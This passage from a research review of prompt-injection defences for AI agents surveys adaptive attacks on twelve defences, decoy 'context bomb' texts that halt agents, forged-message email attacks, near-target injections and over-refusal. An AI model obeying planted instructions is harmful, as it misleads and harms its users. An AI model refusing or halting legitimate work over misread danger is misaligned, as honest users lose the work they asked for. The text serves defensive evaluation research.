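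The refusal counts are probably too high as well. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals with a list of phrases. The list included warnings that something could be misused, which a helpful answer may also contain. In a check of 200 responses, the phrase list marked 50% as refusals, while human reviewers marked 35%.

A model should give little weight to a typed claim of authorisation, since an attacker can type the same words. But the claim should then make no difference. If it makes a refusal more likely, honest users who explain themselves are refused more often than those who don't. The problem could be more serious for an agent, because its system prompt often states that it has permission to investigate threats. If the agent refuses partway through an incident, there may also be nobody available to rephrase the request.

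### Warnings and reassurance

Good calibration also means being less cautious when there is evidence of safety. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) studied this in a simulated negotiation, where an agent selling an invention decides how much to reveal to a buyer's agent. They negotiate in an NDAI zone, a hardware-protected environment that deletes everything if the two sides reach no deal, so in theory the seller can safely reveal the whole idea.

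The researchers ran ten models 2,000 times in total and had another model score how much each seller revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Some sellers could call a tool to verify that the environment was secure.

| What the seller knew | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not protected | 0.303 |
| The environment is protected | 0.445 |
| The environment is protected, and the check passed | 0.468 |
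| The environment is protected, but the check failed | 0.091 |

The failed check cut disclosure in all ten models, by between 40% and 99% compared with the bare claim. With the passed check, seven models revealed more, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640. The other three revealed less, including GPT-4o, whose disclosure fell by about 71%. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can reliably detect signs of danger but cannot reliably verify safety.

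The first half of that conclusion is generous, because the sign of danger was a tool result that plainly reported failure. The sellers' caution after that result also makes sense, because someone had told them the environment was protected and the check contradicted this. Such a contradiction is more alarming than knowing from the start that there is no protection.

The three models that became more guarded after a passed check also had some excuse, because the environment was not protected and the tool returned a simulated result instead of real hardware proof. Even so, an agent that reacts this way would be hard to use. In the finance chief example, the agent calls the number in the company directory to check the payment. The check would have no purpose if the finance chief's confirmation made the agent more suspicious.

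### Text that makes an agent stop

Attackers can exploit over-suspicion, and defenders have already used something similar against attacking agents. *Context Bombs* (July 2026), from the security company Tracebit, tested short texts that trigger a model's safety guardrails. Tracebit gave agents limited access to a simulated company cloud account with about 300 resources and told them to act as attackers. In some runs, the account also contained a decoy secret with one of these texts inside.

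Across five models and 152 runs, the share of runs in which the agent gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. For Claude Opus 4.8 it fell from 93% to 0%. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro gained administrator access and a lasting foothold in 60% of runs without the text and in none with it.

The text in the decoys mostly avoided computer security, because an agent that has broken in evidently doesn't refuse to discuss it. Sensitive biological topics worked best on the Western models, and political topics that are sensitive in China worked best on Chinese models served by Chinese providers. In at least some cases, the provider's filter probably ended the run before the model could respond. Tracebit sells decoys of this kind. Its comparison runs contained no decoy, so a decoy with ordinary text would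 have been a useful extra control.

Agents doing honest work could be vulnerable to the same trick, though this is an inference, because Tracebit published no success rates for them. If a stranger emails such a text to the inbox assistant, the assistant has to read it to summarise the email. If the model or its provider then halts the run, the user gets no summary. An attacker could use this to stop an agent from processing a complaint or investigating a break-in.

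Two details in Tracebit's account support this concern. The company first screened candidate texts on agents doing routine maintenance in a smaller simulated account, so the selection did not depend on the agent behaving like an attacker. It also cites an earlier finding by the security company Socket that malicious software packages contained text written to make the AI tools inspecting them refuse, even though those tools were doing legitimate work. However, an agent already carrying out an attack may be closer to refusing than one summarising mail, so the effect on office work could be smaller. Tracebit also points out that an agent looking for one particular secret for ordinary work is less likely to come across a decoy than an attacker reading every secret. This does not apply to email, which reaches the agent without any search.

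This problem would show up in utility under attack but not in the attack success rate. Training an agent to ignore planted instructions may not help, because a text can trigger a refusal without instructing the agent to do anything.

### Fewer false alarms, and cheaper ones

The most direct remedy in training is to pair each attack with a harmless example that looks the same. For instance, the same email asking for figures could appear once with a user who wants only a summary and once with a user who has told the agent to handle the sender's requests. Other harmless examples can put an honest request at the end of a long prompt or use attack vocabulary in an ordinary security report. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest such examples but leave open how they would affect resistance to attacks.

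*AgentDyn* (2026) points out that most instructions in outside data are harmless and often useful, such as a checkout page's request that the customer log in first. Earlier benchmarks contain few instructions of this kind, so an agent can do well on those benchmarks by ignoring every instruction it finds in outside data.

The harmless examples should also resemble the inputs the agent will handle in use. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results but only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. Horizon-Labs, the filter that did best in Liu's agent tests, was trained on agent-style inputs. It flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo results. In a matched test, it caught 82.2% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%.

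Even a result of zero needs a large sample behind it. If an agent raises no false alarms on *n* independent documents, the true rate could still be as high as about

3 / *n*

with 95% confidence. For 339 documents that is 0.9%, close to agent A's rate. A developer who wanted to show that an agent was as restrained as agent B would need about 3,000 harmless documents without a single false alarm.

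Some false alarms will remain, so the agent's response to them also matters. Asking the user a question disrupts their work much less than abandoning the task. Agent A would ask about 110 questions for every 10,000 documents. At 30 emails a day, that is roughly one question every three days, which most people could tolerate. At 1,000 documents a day, it would be 11 questions a day, and the user might start approving them without reading. The agent should therefore keep its questions for cases like the finance chief's email, where the sender's authority is in doubt and the action is hard to undo.

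When the suspicious text clearly has no authority, the agent can leave it out and carry on. If it wrongly ignores one harmless email out of 30, the user loses only one line of the summary, and a short note about the omission lets them check the email. *CausalArmor* (2026) applies a similar idea to protective software, which often cleans every tool result, adding delay and removing useful information. Its method cleans results only when and where needed. Leaving text out works less well when the task depends on it. For example, an agent can't complete a purchase if it ignores a necessary request to log in.

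Skipping an email also requires the agent to still be running. If a provider's filter halts the whole run over one email, the software around the agent would have to remove that email, return to the step before the agent read it and continue from there.

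## Testing a trained agent on attacks it has not seen

Measured attack success rates for the same model, Meta-SecAlign-70B, range from 5% to 96% on tasks from the same benchmark. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got 5% with a fixed template and 96% with a search that made up to 800 attempts per task. They changed only the attack between these two measurements. *Learning to Inject* reports 22% for a learned attacker with 260 attempts, on a different set of tasks from the benchmark.

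A low success rate for static attacks is weak evidence that an agent is secure, because someone wrote those attacks before seeing the defence. The developer can train on similar text, and the model may then pass by recognising the wording. A real attacker can try attacks on the finished product and drop the ones that fail.

Static tests also become less informative as models improve. AgentDojo's standard template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, whether the model had no defence or any of the seven that Nasr and colleagues added, so it couldn't show whether those defences had any effect. The search succeeded on 75% of tasks against the undefended model.

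### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences of four kinds. Three add text to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimised to block jailbreaks. Three train the model's weights, four are filters, and two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. One of these, MELON, runs the agent again with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON attributes it to planted text.

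Each attack repeats a cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. Nasr and colleagues used four versions:

- The gradient attack uses the model's internals to work out which changes of wording should help. The team considers this method unreliable for text and used it only on RPO.
- The reinforcement-learning attack trains an attacker model over 32 sessions per case, with five attempts in each. The attacker also reads the method section of the defence's own paper.
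- The search attack has Gemini-2.5 Pro rewrite promising attempts, while a second model scores each result from 1 to 10.
- The human attack was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows the best automated result for each defence. For search attacks, the agent ran on Gemini-2.5 Pro, except when testing Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Kind | Defence | Attack | Success rate |
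|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Search | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95% |
| | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Weight training | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Search | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
| | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| | Model Armor | Search | 90% |
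| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | over 80% |
| | MELON | Search | 89% |

These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. Circuit Breakers and RPO were tested against jailbreaks, StruQ's attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase, and the Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task.

The Meta-SecAlign result matters most for endogenous training because it can be compared directly with the undefended Llama model. Training reduced the success rate of the static template from 35% to 5%, but that of the search only from 100% to 96%. Training did slow the attacker down, raising the median number of attempts before the first success from 14 to 37.

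Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a difference of about 22 tasks out of 80. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness, which is too strong for this model. They expect a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test one.

The contest's participants and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The participants together broke all of them, while the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination and the search ran once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one broke about 75% and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

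Nasr and colleagues conclude from these results that developers should require a defence to withstand automated attacks, but shouldn't treat this as proof that it is secure or train to beat one particular attack. Developers should also have people attack the system, and tell those people how the defence works. Academics should try to break their own defences by hand and release them in a form that others can easily attack. The researchers also warn against relying on models as judges. One of their attackers earned high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which exploited the scoring but revealed little about the defence, so they checked every reported success by hand.

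### Attackers that see less

After each attempt, the search attack uses the agent's output and, when attacking a filter, the filter's confidence score. A stranger sending an email would lack this information. *Learning to Inject* objects that access to the agent's output is unrealistic for planted instructions. Two newer automated testers work with less information.

In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker learns only whether its text worked. The text sits in one place, such as a hotel review, where agents with different user requests will read it, and its score is the number of agents it hijacks. Gemini-3.1-Pro rewrites the text six times, each time looking at the best attempts so far and guessing what kind of defence is active.

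Even this small budget exposed weak defences. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the PIGuard filter stopped every static attack but let 28.0% of AutoDojo's through. Another filter, DataFilter, let through 12.6% of static attacks and 33.4% of AutoDojo's. Defences that restrict where data can flow or which tools the agent may call held up better, though CaMeL, the most effective overall, reduced benign utility the most on four of the five main models. All ten defences in the study operate outside the model, so AutoDojo's results don't yet show how well endogenous training works. Researchers could use the same attacker, unmodified, to test a trained agent.

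Ma and colleagues also found that an attack's chance of success depends on how much the user's request leaves to outside content. A request to change an address to a stated one leaves nothing open, while a request to do everything on an online to-do list means the agent takes its actions from the list. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo succeeded on 17.3% of fully specified tasks and 54.2% of those that left the action open. A test that uses only precise requests will therefore make an agent look safer than it is for users who delegate freely.

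AutoInject, the attacker in *Learning to Inject*, addresses the problem that a learning attacker gets no useful feedback while every attempt fails. It adds a reward for coming closer:

*R* = *α r_sec* + *β r_util* + *γ r_pref*

Here *r_sec* records whether the attack worked, and *r_util* records whether the agent also finished the user's task. A separate model compares the new text with the best one so far, and *r_pref* is the probability it gives that the new text is stronger, which can be high even if both texts failed. Against GPT-5-nano on banking tasks, AutoInject succeeded 36.6% of the time with the comparison and 25.0% without it.

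Across all 949 combinations of user task and attacker goal in AgentDojo, AutoInject succeeded 58.0% of the time against Gemini-2.5-flash, compared with 23.6% for the best template. Its 22% success rate against Meta-SecAlign is less certain because it may have come from only 32 cases, a sample size with which the reported rates are all consistent. With that sample, AutoInject would have succeeded seven times, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 39%, and the best template would have succeeded once.

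The paper also describes a difficulty in scoring cautious agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, but AgentDojo has no user to answer. Such an agent resists the attack but doesn't complete the task, although in ordinary use it might have done both.

### What the main benchmarks contain

Each of these benchmarks gives an agent simulated tools and a user's task, then puts hostile text where the agent may read it.

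| Benchmark | Tasks | Attacks supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 97 user tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack | Fixed templates, to which researchers can add their own |
| Agent Security Bench (ASB) | Agents with tools in ten kinds of application | Fixed |
| AgentDyn | Open-ended shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, some with useful instructions from third parties | Fixed |
| DTaP-Bench | More than 50 simulated environments in 14 fields, modelled on services such as PayPal and Google Workspace | Fixed, with a separate attacking agent |

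AgentDojo's built-in attacks almost never succeed against current models. Besides the zero success rate for GPT-5 Mini, Ma and colleagues measured 0.3% for an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. DTaP-Bench can still distinguish between models, since its static attacks succeeded about half the time against an undefended Qwen3.6-27B.

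AgentDojo's tasks remain useful when combined with better attacks. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes a framework intended for adding new defences and adaptive attacks, rather than a fixed test, and notes that a weak defence can easily stop any one attack. Later researchers who reported results only for the built-in attacks were using the part of the framework most likely to go out of date.

### What zero successes can show

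A test with no successful attacks has the same limitation as one with no false alarms. TAP failed on all 40 tasks against one of PIPETTE's agents, but if the tasks are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as the following, at 95% one-sided confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%

An agent that attacks succeed against 7.2% of the time would still get through 40 test tasks unharmed one time in twenty. A test of 40 tasks with no successful attacks therefore puts a 95% upper bound of 7.2% on the attack success rate. To bring that bound below 1%, a tester needs about 300 tasks with no successful attacks. The bound applies only to attacks and tasks like those in the sample.

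The attacker's number of attempts matters as much as the number of tasks. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a *p* = 0.1% chance of success and an attacker makes *k* = 800 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55%. A developer could truthfully report that the agent resisted 99.9% of attempts, even though an attacker who tried 800 times would probably get in.

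But attempts are rarely independent, and very different agents can have the same 0.1% average. If every attempt on every task has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, 800 attempts per task break 55% of tasks. If attacks always succeed on one task in a thousand and never on the rest, 800 attempts per task break only 0.1% of them. Anthropic publishes real figures for comparison in its system cards, the safety testing reports that accompany its models.

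| Model and test | One attempt | Number of later attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the Opus 5 figures from Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). In every row the measured rate is below the rate the formula predicts for independent attempts, presumably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. An adaptive attacker could exceed the predicted rate, since it learns from its failures. So a tester has to measure the rate at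 800 attempts rather than calculate it from the rate at one.

### Recent scores from developers and contests

The latest models are easiest to compare on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. Schneier quotes these attack success rates within 15 attempts from Anthropic's Opus 5 system card of July 2026.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
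| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

*Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (The Space Lab, 2026) says the benchmark consists of 1,130 deduplicated attacks in 28 scenarios. This appears to be a stored collection, which would make even this test largely static. Results for Opus 4.8 show how much that could matter. VentureBeat reported that 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against it on this benchmark, but 7.03% did in a coding environment with Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker. The scenarios differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. With Anthropic's extra safeguards on, Shade's success rate fell to 2.09%.

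Results with and without safeguards need to be reported separately because safeguards aren't part of the model's own judgement. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time without safeguards. With "auto mode", which screens what the model reads and reviews risky actions, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on that second result. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%. The 3.70% rate without safeguards is the fairer measure of what training achieved.

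The newer Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

OpenAI's tests use different attacks, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from other tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports August failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% on direct attacks, where the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and 3.77% on planted instructions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports October robustness scores for GPT-6 Sol of 99.99% and 97.13%, or failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%.

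The direct figure for GPT-5.6 needs particular care because the model was trained against the same attacking model that tested it. OpenAI's GPT-Red generated those attacks, and The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6.

Public contests bring in attackers whom the developer didn't choose. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early contest, held in spring 2025, in which participants attacked agents running on 22 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one run by Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, and the success rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

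The success rate per submission depends heavily on who submits the attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, attacks on Gemini-2.5-flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. The filter is very unlikely to have made the model more vulnerable, so the difference probably comes from differences in the attacks submitted. The number of scenarios that somebody eventually broke is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

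Contests also go out of date as developers train on the results. Gray Swan has held repeated rounds since late 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week bug bounty in which people attack production agents, including the software around the model.

### A test for self-taught awareness

No published test measures how ClawdGo's agent handles unseen attacks, and the agent scores its own work. A suitable test would need to check whether lessons from some kinds of threat help with others. The agent could train on nine of ClawdGo's twelve dimensions and be tested on the other three. Four rounds, each holding out a different three, would test every dimension once.

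Related dimensions should stay together. If the agent practised phishing relay and the test was on social engineering, it would already have seen much the same tricks. One reasonable division is:

| Round | Dimensions kept out of training |
|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection, memory poisoning, supply chain |
| 2 | Phishing relay, social engineering, insider risk |
| 3 | Credential misuse, privacy leakage, data handling |
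| 4 | Unsafe network exposure, compliance, incident response |

The tester has to remove the three dimensions from the schedule, the scenario library and the starting rules. The agent should then use simulated tools, not just describe what it would do.

A tester should run the same model on the same tasks with an empty memory, with the memory it built in training, and with a page of advice written by a person. The tester should also score the nine practised dimensions separately from the others, because an agent that improves only on those nine has learned particular attacks.

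A different model, helped by people if possible, should write the attacks. Nasr and colleagues advise telling attackers about the defence, so this model should know the agent's rules. It also has to adapt its attacks separately to each version of the agent. Attacks refined against the version with an empty memory would be static when used on the trained version, and would make it look more secure than it is.

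Where possible, code should check what the agent did, such as whether it sent a file or changed a payment. People should judge the unclear cases without knowing which memory the agent had. Round 4 also needs written company rules to judge against. If the agent asks a question, a simulated user or colleague should answer so that the task can continue.

Like the training, the test needs harmless tasks matched to the attacks. For example, the finance chief's urgent payment request could be genuine, and the agent could confirm it through the company directory.

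Two training runs can leave an agent with different rules, so testing one set of notes on a hundred tasks measures only that set. The tester should repeat the whole training, perhaps five times, and report every result along with the average. The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the effect the tester hopes to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 30% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 120 independent tasks per condition, or 30 in each round.

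The adaptive attacks would account for most of the cost. At 800 attempts per task, 120 tasks could require 96,000 agent runs for each condition, though a search that stops at its first success would usually need far fewer. A tester with less money could allow 50 attempts and publish the success rate after each number of attempts, so readers can see whether it was still rising at the fiftieth.

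## How far learned defences carry over to new threats

The attacks an agent meets in use will differ from its training attacks, sometimes slightly and sometimes completely. The smallest difference is a new wording of a strategy the agent has practised against. Larger differences are, in increasing order, an unfamiliar strategy, unfamiliar tools and tasks, a new medium such as images, and a new type of attack, such as a poisoned memory entry or a malicious add-on. The evidence that defences carry over gets weaker as the difference grows.

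### From new wording to new types of attack

Meta-SecAlign failed at the shortest distance. It resisted fixed templates but gave way to most attacks that a search had revised against it. SecPO trains on searched attacks and holds up much better. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chen and colleagues measured these success rates for three attack methods that they had kept out of training:

| Attack method | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
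|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| TAP | 84.6% | 12.2% |
| PISmith | 95.1% | 7.0% |

The results for Qwen3.6-27B were similar. All three methods look for anything that works, so they may find new strategies as well as new wordings. The results don't separate the two.

Carry-over to new strategies seems to depend on how many strategies the training covered, as the comparison of PIPETTE with narrower attack generators suggested.

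SecPO's training examples contain no tool calls, yet its protection carried over to agents, even when the attacker planted text in several places. In 123 tasks from the DTaP benchmark, the attacker attached instructions to at least two of the agent's tools. The attack succeeded in 4 of these tasks against SecPO, 41 against Meta-SecAlign and 63 against the undefended model.

The trained agent also kept using ordinary data from its tools. In one shopping task, the user wanted a different pair of running shoes if the pair bought that day was rated below 4.0. The agent found a rating of 3.2 and bought a better-rated pair within the $100 budget. An agent that had learned to ignore everything in a tool result would have failed this task. For images, the evidence is limited to one attack method, which never succeeded against one model trained with SecPO on text alone.

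Poisoned memory resembles the training examples less, because the planted text comes back as one of the agent's own notes. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with the Graphiti memory system, the agent seldom obeyed refined planted text on first reading, but obeyed it much more often in a later session. The later sessions gave the attack more chances, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an agent may obey text in its notes that it would ignore in an email.

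Malicious add-ons pose a different problem, because the owner wants the agent to follow an add-on's instructions. If the software labels an add-on as untrusted, the agent ignores instructions its owner wanted it to follow, but if the add-on is labelled as trusted, the training gives the agent no reason to resist. A useful test would pair honest and malicious add-ons under the same label, so that the agent had to judge what each one does.

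### Attacks that resemble the user's own task

An attack can also get through in plain words if its goal is close to what the user asked for. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this near-target prompt injection. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to write a public announcement for a workshop from planning notes that give a start time of 10 a.m. An attacker who can add text to the notes might tell the assistant to print an unrelated word. A subtler attacker might tell it to give the start time as 11 a.m. The announcement would still look good, but people following it would arrive an hour late.

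Many benchmark attacks pursue goals unrelated to the user's task. Searching through hundreds of wordings for one such goal does not show whether a different goal would have been easier to achieve.

Gong and colleagues define the goals they are interested in as a set. Let *y_ref* be a correct answer, *d* a measure of how much two answers differ, and *D* the set of answers that are wrong or harmful. The near targets are

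{*y* : *d*(*y*, *y_ref*) ≤ *ε*} ∩ *D*

or in words, the wrong or harmful answers that lie within a distance *ε* of the correct one. This describes the aim rather than the procedure, because the researchers did not set a value for *ε*. They asked a language model to propose targets that kept most of the correct answer.

NTBench is built from existing tasks. For question answering, summarising and similar work, a model first answered the task with no attack present. For agent tasks, the next correct action came from the original benchmark's solution. A generator then wrote a wrong or harmful variation of that answer or action, along with an instruction asking for it. In one banking task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment for the amount they usually pay for Spotify, and the correct action is a payment of 50 on 1 April. One attack changes the date to 2 April, and another changes the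 amount to 51.

A changed answer isn't always wrong, so a language model discarded variations that were still correct or not harmful. For wrong actions by agents, a simple rule discarded any action that appeared later in the correct solution. Three experts then checked 600 of the remaining targets and, by majority, confirmed between 86.7% and 98.0% of them, depending on the type.

Each model faced three attacks of each kind per task, none of them adapted to the model. The table shows the share of 1,399 language tasks on which at least one attack worked. The first results column covers standard attacks with unrelated goals.

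| Model | Unrelated goal | Wrong answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |

For every model, a single attempt to make it give a wrong answer succeeded more often than three attempts to make it pursue an unrelated goal. The gap was widest when the task was to write the next line of a program. GPT-5.6 Sol never followed an unrelated instruction there, but at least one of the three wrong-answer attacks worked in 56.6% of cases. The models are harder to compare with one another because GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek ran with reasoning switched off, while most of the others ran with it set to low.

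The pattern also held for agents. On AgentDojo, attacks with unrelated goals succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 1.6% of the time, compared with 21.5% for attacks that called for wrong actions. On AgentDyn, the rates were 6.3% and 31.6%. The true gaps may be somewhat smaller, because a near-target attack counted as a success as soon as the agent made the specified tool call, while an attack with an unrelated goal had to pass the benchmark's own check of the outcome.

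In some of the failures on language tasks, the model may have trusted the planted text as a source rather than obeyed it as a command. An instruction to give a particular wrong answer also suggests that the answer is right, and a model answering from a document is supposed to rely on that document. The harm to the user is the same, but training a model to ignore commands would not prevent it.

Gong and colleagues did not test the undefended Llama model that Meta-SecAlign started from, so we can't tell from their figures whether its training helped. The DTaP results partly address this by including an undefended baseline for a different base model, Qwen3.6-27B. When injections were close to the user's task, attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time against the undefended model, 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign and 12.3% against SecPO. Meta-SecAlign's training, which uses randomly chosen instructions,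 had almost no effect on these attacks. SecPO's stronger training attacks and better loss greatly reduced their success, although none of its training was designed for injections close to the user's task.

A trainer can also train a model directly on near targets. *LocalAlign* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team as NTBench, describes a method that starts from a model with an existing defence. A generator writes instructions whose answers are close but not identical to the correct answer, and training emphasises the closest ones most. LocalAlign was not among the seven models in the NTBench study, so those results don't show whether it fixes the weakness.

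### The argument that some attacks will always work

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that more training of this kind cannot help if the right decision depends on something the agent cannot find out. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on its sender, recipient and subject, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it may be shared. For example, a patient's test results can properly go to their doctor but not to their employer.

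The paper extends this from sharing information to taking actions. If an email requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it, the wording doesn't settle whether the agent should pay. That depends on whether the department head did approve it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the situation.
2. The agent can verify some of these facts but not others.
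3. An attacker can sometimes make a situation look exactly like one in which the action would be appropriate.
4. An agent can respond only to what it observes, so it will act with the same probability in both situations.

Let *p* be that probability. When the request is an attack, the agent makes an error by acting, with probability *p*. When the request is genuine, it makes an error by not acting, with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates therefore satisfy

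*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

and at least one of them must be ½ or more. An agent that always responds in the same way gets one of the two situations wrong every time.

The mathematics follows easily from the premises, so the argument depends on how often attackers can produce such a situation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had not authorised it to send anything. A second copy of the model wrote emails meant to make a reply seem appropriate, and revised them up to 15 times in each of three runs. The assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, up from 0.67% before the emails were revised. The best of these emails, reused unchanged, also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

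The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it below the new email. This shows that current models are easy to fool, but not that the two situations were impossible to tell apart, since software with access to the user's sent mail could have looked for the original message. The simplest check was to ask the user, but the assistant's instructions told it to send mail directly when appropriate, without asking.

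Existing training did not help with this kind of judgement. In a test with the paper's matched emails, users asked only for tasks such as a summary. An undefended Llama-3.3-70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed some authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. Meta-SecAlign, the same model with extra training, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. The training may have taught the model to resist typical injection phrases, which these emails lacked, but that would not explain why it did worse than the original model.

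Meta-SecAlign's training made it less likely than Llama to warn the user. On 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent an unauthorised email. But when told to report suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and Meta-SecAlign only 54.6%. This is a predictable side effect of training a model to behave as if planted text weren't there.

Giving the agent more context worked better. In one experiment, a user let a colleague make certain kinds of request, and the colleague then asked for something the user hadn't allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time at first, but 7.0% after it had handled some legitimate requests from the same colleague. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5%.

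In another experiment, a colleague's email made an authorised request and also asked the agent to write to an outside contact, which was not authorised. GPT-5.2 wrote to the contact in 65% of scenarios. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, its rate fell to 12% and GPT-5.4's fell from 34% to zero. Many of these failures therefore occurred because the agent lacked information that the user could have given in one sentence.

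### What the argument proves about error rates

The proof shows that an agent cannot avoid both kinds of error when a genuine request and an attack look identical to it. It does not show that the overall error rate must be high. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests, of which 50 are impossible to classify from the evidence, and five of those 50 are attacks. If the agent refuses all 50, it wrongly turns down 45 genuine requests, or 0.45% of its work, and none of the five attacks succeeds. In general, if a share *s* of requests is ambiguous in this way and a fraction *a* of those are attacks, the lowest possible error rate from them is

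*s* × min(*a*, 1 − *a*)

which may be very small.

This calculation is weak because attackers can influence *s*. An attacker who learns which claims the agent cannot verify will use those claims every time. If the agent accepts them, nearly all such attacks will succeed, however rare such claims are in its ordinary work. The owner can still keep the attack success rate low by having the agent reject every claim of that type. The agent will then also reject genuine requests, and how much this matters depends on its job. An agent that only summarises mail loses almost nothing, but one that pays refunds based on emailed approvals might be unable to do most of its work.

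The proof also assumes that the agent has finished checking. If it calls the department head before paying, the answer is new evidence that distinguishes the genuine request from the attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a trusted verifier would remove the ambiguity, and that they have not proved such ambiguous cases exist in every deployment. They predict that these cases will become more common as agents work with less supervision. This is plausible, since a fully autonomous agent has fewer people to ask, but it is not part of the proof.

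### Low attack rates and reliable labels

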